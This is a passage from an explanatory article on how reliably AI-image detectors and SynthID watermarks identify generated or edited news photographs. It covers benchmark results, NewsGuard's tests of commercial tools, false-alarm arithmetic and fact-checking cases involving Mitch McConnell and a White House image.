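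The averages get close at the higher rates, but a classifier that uses all 320 channels separates the two kinds of image much better. After training on photographs compressed at 0.25 bits per pixel and images from Stable Diffusion XL, it told new examples apart with 97.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 91.7 per cent for photographs at 0.75 bits per pixel and the same generator. It was 94.5 per cent on Midjourney 5 and 83.9 per cent on Adobe's Firefly, but only 53.8 per cent on GLIDE. Shrinking the pictures to 70 per cent of their size lowered accuracy for photographs at 0.75 bits per pixel to 63.1 per cent.

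This cue can explain why a detector flagged a real photograph, but it can't show that a picture is real. The generated images in the test had not been through JPEG AI, and a forger could easily save a fake in that format, in which case its code would show rounding too. Bergmann and colleagues suggest using the cue to adjust how much confidence to place in a detector's result, which is sensible as long as nobody takes signs of JPEG AI compression as proof that a photograph is real.

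Later work has begun to test detectors on JPEG AI images. *Chroma Clues* (2026), which introduces a detector based on colour statistics, adds three JPEG AI settings to the usual tests with JPEG, blur, noise and resizing. The NTIRE 2026 challenge also included JPEG AI among its distortions.

### How many people use it?

Hardly anybody seems to use JPEG AI yet. The JPEG committee's overview names only one device, a Huawei Mate50 Pro, which decoded large pictures in a proof-of-concept demonstration. In December 2025, Ascenso and colleagues also called smartphone decoding a "demo". No browser, camera or social platform appears to support the format.

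The standard is only just complete enough for products. ISO, the international standards body, published the file format in April 2026 and the document that defines the three decoder profiles in June. JPEG's work plan still lists ISO's editions of the reference software and the conformance tests as under development.

The results above do not apply to JPEG XL, which is easy to confuse with JPEG AI but does not rebuild pictures with a neural network. JPEG XL is a conventional format that had reached all major browsers by October 2026, according to Archibald (2026), in *JPEG XL vs AVIF for web use-cases*. If a detector flags a genuine news photograph today, JPEG AI is very unlikely to be the reason.

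## How reliable are detectors on news photographs?

Journalists and readers mostly use commercial detectors, which are websites that take an uploaded picture and return a percentage. The research benchmarks above cover academic detectors, and published tests of commercial ones on news pictures are small. One of the most useful is *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), published in May 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It tested five tools on 15 authentic images of that year's Iran war.

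### Fifteen images from the Iran war

The images came from Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times, The Guardian and Google Earth. The team made two altered versions of each, using ChatGPT for five images, Google's Gemini for five and xAI's Grok for five. For the light edit, they asked the AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed what the picture meant, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship or smoke over an intact nuclear site. The team used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50 per cent or more as "AI-generated".

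The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group received that verdict.

| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | – |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The cell for Hive's results on heavy edits is blank because NewsGuard's count and percentage don't match, but NewsGuard ranks Hive and Sightengine as the two tools that missed the most.

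Ten of the 75 verdicts on authentic images (13.33 per cent) were wrong. The error rate ranged from zero for Hive and Sightengine to 40 per cent for ScamAI. With only 15 authentic images, these rates are very rough. A tool that wrongly flags 10 per cent of photographs would still get all 15 right about one time in five. ScamAI's true rate could plausibly be between 16 and 68 per cent.

The verdicts on light edits are harder to score because the companies disagree about what a detector should flag. A co-founder of ScamAI told NewsGuard that it counts any picture with an AI filter as manipulated. Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant to flag only wholly generated or heavily edited images. Both definitions are defensible, but an editor needs to know which one applies. ScamAI flagged 14 of the light edits and 12 of the heavy ones, so its verdict would not help anyone tell a light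 edit, such as brightening, from a heavy one, such as an invented missile strike.

Running several tools doesn't remove the uncertainty. On 35 of the 45 images, at least one tool disagreed with the others.

People can also use a false positive as propaganda. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that he had been killed or maimed. X users then shared a Hive result that gave the video a 96.9 per cent probability of being AI-generated, and claimed this proved he was dead. Comparisons with other images of the café confirmed the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background caused the error, but Hive didn't answer their questions.

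### What other tests found

For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, syndicated in March 2026, New York Times reporters ran more than 1,000 scans of images, video and audio through over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools recognised that a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing was AI-generated, although ChatGPT did not. They had more trouble with a picture of an invented seaside port that showed few visible signs of AI. Overall, the tools did better on real images than on fakes.

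Most of the detectors in the Times test missed AI edits of real photographs, whereas three of the five that NewsGuard tested caught at least 12 of the 15 heavy edits. The two tests used different pictures and a different mix of tools. Results like these also go out of date quickly, and several companies told the Times they were about to release better versions.

### Does compression explain the false positives?

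Executives at three companies gave NewsGuard explanations for the false positives. ScamAI's co-founder said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and the head of AI or Not mentioned low image quality. The head of ZeroGPT blamed resizing and compression, along with the unusual lighting, high contrast and blur common in pictures from war zones.

NewsGuard's test can't confirm any of this, because the team did not vary the compression or size of the photographs. In the academic tests, ordinary JPEG compression mostly made detectors flag fewer images, while resizing made SAFE flag far more, so resizing is a more promising explanation. Testing it would require running the same news photographs through the same tools at full size, after resizing alone, and after compression alone.

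An early test of one of these tools also found that compression mainly causes it to miss fakes. In 2023, Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* reported that AI or Not had identified all 100 test images from the image generator Midjourney as AI-generated. These were PNG files of 1.2 to about 2.2 megabytes. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, then compressed ten of them to between 300 and 500 kilobytes. The tool classified seven of the ten as real, including all the photorealistic ones. It still identified the other three, which were drawings and paintings, as AI-generated.

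Compression did not cause the same trouble with real photographs. AI or Not correctly classified six of seven compressed ones and gave no verdict on the other. Low image quality doesn't seem to explain its errors on uncompressed photographs either, because it wrongly flagged six of 20 prize-winning or commended entries from a photography contest, most of them sharp, detailed and high-resolution. The samples were tiny, and the files may have been resized as well as compressed. The tool may also have changed in the three years since, so the result is useful as history and as a model for a larger test, but it is weak evidence of how AI or Not performs now.

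### How many of the alarms are false?

Suppose a picture desk checks 1,000 photographs, 50 of them fake, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes. If the detector also wrongly flags 13.33 per cent of real photographs, the average in NewsGuard's test, it will flag 45 fakes and about 127 of the 950 real photographs. Only about 26 per cent of the flagged pictures would be fake.

In general, if p is the share of pictures that are fake, t the share of fakes that the tool catches and f its false positive rate, then

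share of alarms that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The answer depends heavily on p, as the table shows for the same detector.

| Fakes among 1,000 pictures | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Missed fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 132 | 6% | 1 |
| 50 | 45 | 127 | 26% | 5 |
| 250 | 225 | 100 | 69% | 25 |

The last row is closer to the work of a fact-checking organisation. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity checks. But Full Fact investigates claims that already look doubtful. A news desk that scans every picture from its agencies should expect a far lower share of fakes, so most of its alarms would be false.

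A clean result also adds less than it seems to. When 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake, the tool passes 828, and 99.4 per cent of these are real, but 95 per cent of all the pictures were real already.

For nine out of ten alarms to be correct with 50 fakes, the tool could wrongly flag only five of the 950 real photographs, or about 0.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a tool's false-alarm rate is below that, a tester would need to run it on about 600 real photographs with no false alarms. NewsGuard's 15 photographs are too few to show that a tool is good enough for this job, though they can reveal a bad one.

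### SynthID, a watermark placed at generation

SynthID avoids much of this problem by looking for an invisible watermark rather than inferring from accidental traces whether an image is generated. Google DeepMind developed the watermark, and participating companies add it to images as their tools produce them.

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how it works. One neural network, the encoder f, makes slight changes to the finished image x. Another, the decoder g, looks for those changes. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

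loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

while keeping the visible difference between x and f(x) below a fixed limit. Here τ is a random everyday change, such as cropping or compression. The first term penalises the networks when the decoder misses a mark after such a change, and the second when it sees a mark in an unmarked image. A stronger mark would survive more processing but would be easier to see.

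Gowal and colleagues tested the version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly found a mark in an average of 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. It found 99.98 per cent of the marks when the strength of each change was random and 99.72 per cent when every change was at its harshest. In the hardest cases, which combined several changes at their harshest settings, it found 98.06 per cent. These results are far better than those of the trace detectors on processed images, but Google was testing its own system, and the test excluded deliberate attacks, such as using another generative model to redraw the picture and remove the mark.

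A detector of this kind can also return no verdict. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing a new picture's score with the scores of a large set of unmarked images. If four of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new picture, the calculation is (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.0005. An unmarked image would very rarely score this high, so the detector can reject the possibility that the picture is unmarked. A matching calculation with marked images tests whether the score is too low for a marked one. If the detector can reject neither possibility, it returns no verdict.

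With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the picture desk in the earlier example would get about one false alarm from its 950 real photographs instead of 127. But it would find only the fakes that carry the mark, so if half of the 50 fakes came from generators outside the scheme, those 25 would pass.

The scheme has grown quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT and its other tools would carry SynthID (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). On 7 October, Kohli announced a public website for checking files (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). It covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Constantin, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, 2026). It does not cover many other generators, including open-source ones that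 anyone can run at home.

A detected mark is strong evidence that a participating AI tool produced or edited the file, but it doesn't show which. Google's sample result uses the words "made or edited with Google AI". A photographer who used such a tool to brighten a genuine picture could get the same result as someone who invented the whole scene. Someone could also try to discredit a real photograph by making a trivial edit with a participating tool and circulating the marked copy.

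If the detector finds no mark, the picture may still be a fake. OpenAI says its checker may find nothing in an image from its own tools if the image predates the scheme or comes from an unsupported product, or if compression, cropping, noise or editing has degraded the watermark. Other companies' marks can be more fragile. Constantin notes that in July, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed cropped versions of images from Meta's own generator.

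OpenAI also attaches a signed record to each image, using a standard called C2PA. The record can include which tool made the file and when, which is more information than the watermark carries. Some cameras and news organisations use the same standard to certify real photographs. But the record is metadata, so a screenshot or an upload can remove it, whereas the watermark is in the pixels.

### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

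In July 2026, fact-checkers dealt with a fake and a genuine picture of Mitch McConnell within a week. McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, had gone to hospital in June and had hardly appeared in public since. On 7 July, an X user posted an image of him in a hospital bed, apparently on life support.

In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, a fact check for Lead Stories, Payne (2026) ran the image through OpenAI's checker. It found a SynthID watermark, which meant that the image came from OpenAI's tools. Payne also pointed to waxy skin and tubes that merged into one another, and found no credible news report of McConnell being on life support. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) describes what appears to be the same image, and reports that Snopes also found the watermark and that it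 had survived screenshots on Reddit and X.

The choice of checker mattered because Gemini then recognised only watermarks from Google's own tools. It would probably have found no watermark in this image, even though the image contained one that Google had developed.

On 12 July, Mitch McConnell's office released a photograph of him beside his wife in a rehabilitation facility, holding a newspaper. Some social media users said AI had generated it. Others said it dated from 2023, when he had recovered from an earlier fall, and X's chatbot Grok gave the same date. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) examined both claims.

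The fact-checkers found no copy of the photograph from before 12 July. Pictures from May 2023 showed McConnell in the same red checked shirt, but under a jacket at the Capitol. A *Washington Post* reporter said the newspaper in his hand matched the sports page of the paper's 12 July edition. This is the best evidence against the claim that the photograph was taken in 2023, three years before that page existed. However, a forger could have pasted the page into an old picture.

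PolitiFact asked two forensic experts to look for signs of AI or editing in the image. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analysed the pixels with a method from his laboratory, and Hany Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI. Google's and OpenAI's checkers found no watermark, but this is much weaker evidence against AI generation because another generator could have made the image.

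Critics had treated the blurred newsprint and a differently cropped copy on McConnell's website as signs of forgery. Stamm said that distance, viewing angle, resolution and the camera's compression normally blur small text. The cropped copy had the same shape as the website's other pictures, so someone had probably trimmed it to fit. Stamm also warned that sending a picture online can change its metadata, so there is no certain way to tell when it was taken.

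### When the checker contradicts itself

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same file when reporters asked it to check for SynthID. The file was a picture the White House posted on 22 January 2026 of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed.

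According to Gemini's first answer, SynthID had found signs of Google AI in the crying image and in a cropped copy, and Noem's version appeared to be the original. Its second answer, later that day, described the crying image as authentic and Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, and did not mention SynthID. According to its third answer, SynthID showed that the image was not made with Google AI. Google could not reproduce the first result and never explained the difference, so nobody outside the company can tell which answer about the watermark was right.

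Google said in an announcement quoted by Gizmodo that Gemini would check for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning", which means its reply isn't the detector's raw output. The second answer never mentioned SynthID, so it may have contained only that reasoning.

Fact-checkers at Lead Stories later established a fault in Gemini's watermark checks. In *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk describes testing it with one real and one generated photograph, and one real and one generated video. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded two files in turn and asked about the watermark each time. Gemini always repeated its first result for the second file, so it could report a watermark in a real picture uploaded after a generated one, or miss the watermark in a generated picture uploaded after a real one. On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that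 it had fixed the problem.

No source connects that fault to the White House picture. Simple repetition would not explain the first answer about the picture either, because Gemini gave different results for different files.

On 21 October, two weeks after the public launch of Google's separate detector website, Full Fact (2026) reported that the site had labelled five images posted by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said that they were not. Google then updated the detector. The denials don't prove that no AI tool was used on the images, and the error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many images were tested. These cases still give journalists reason to look for other evidence before calling a politician's photograph fake. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images, but advises against relying on it alone.

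### How a fact-checker combines the evidence

The original file is the best place to start, if the photographer or the person who posted the picture will supply it. It may still have its metadata and a C2PA record, and it keeps more of the fine detail that pixel tests need. A photographer may also have other frames from the same few seconds, which are much harder to fake consistently than one picture. If only a copy from social media is available, a detector's score is weaker evidence, particularly when it classifies the picture as real.

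The next step is to search for earlier copies. Noem's version was the most useful evidence about the White House picture because readers could compare the two and see what had changed. It was not proof by itself, since whoever posts first may also have edited the image. But Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said Levy Armstrong had not cried, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. An earlier copy can also reveal that a real photograph has a false caption, which no AI detector can do.

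Journalists can check location and timing without forensic software. PolitiFact advises comparing street and shop signs with online maps and looking for other pictures of the same event. More than one camera would probably record the sinking of an American aircraft carrier, for instance. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for investigative journalists, gives the example of a video purportedly showing a missile strike on Iran's Evin prison. The shrubs in it were bare, although the strike was supposed to have happened in summer. Somebody had generated the video from a 2023 photograph.

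Shadows and perspective can add evidence that survives compression well, but the examiner has to apply the geometry correctly. A real building seen from a corner has at least two vanishing points, because the horizontal edges on its two visible sides meet at different points, yet the same guide treats several vanishing points in one building as a sign of AI. Perspective can also make shadows from one sun spread apart, so the guide's advice to check that all shadows point in the same direction can fail on a genuine photograph. It is sounder to check, as described earlier, that lines from shadows through the objects that cast them meet at the light.

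A detector's score then becomes one piece of evidence among several. Emmanuelle Saliba, a former ABC journalist who works for Farid's detection company, GetReal, calls its product one "layer of confirmation" in Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025). The effect of an alarm is easiest to calculate with odds. In the example with 50 fakes and 950 real photographs, the odds that a picture is fake start at 1 to 19. An alarm is 6.75 times as likely for a fake as for a real photograph (90 per cent divided by 13.33 per cent), so it raises the odds to 6.75 to 19, the same 26 per cent chance as before.

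Suppose the shadows are also inconsistent, and that a careful examiner finds inconsistent shadows in 40 per cent of fakes and 2 per cent of real photographs. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them on news pictures. The finding multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by 20, to 135 to 19, which raises the probability to 88 per cent.

That multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. This is probably true of shadow lines and pixel traces, but it may not be true of two commercial detectors, because the same blur or resizing could mislead both. If their errors were independent, two detectors with NewsGuard's average false positive rate would both flag only 1.8 per cent of real photographs, or 17 of the 950. If they always made the same mistakes, all 127 false alarms would remain.
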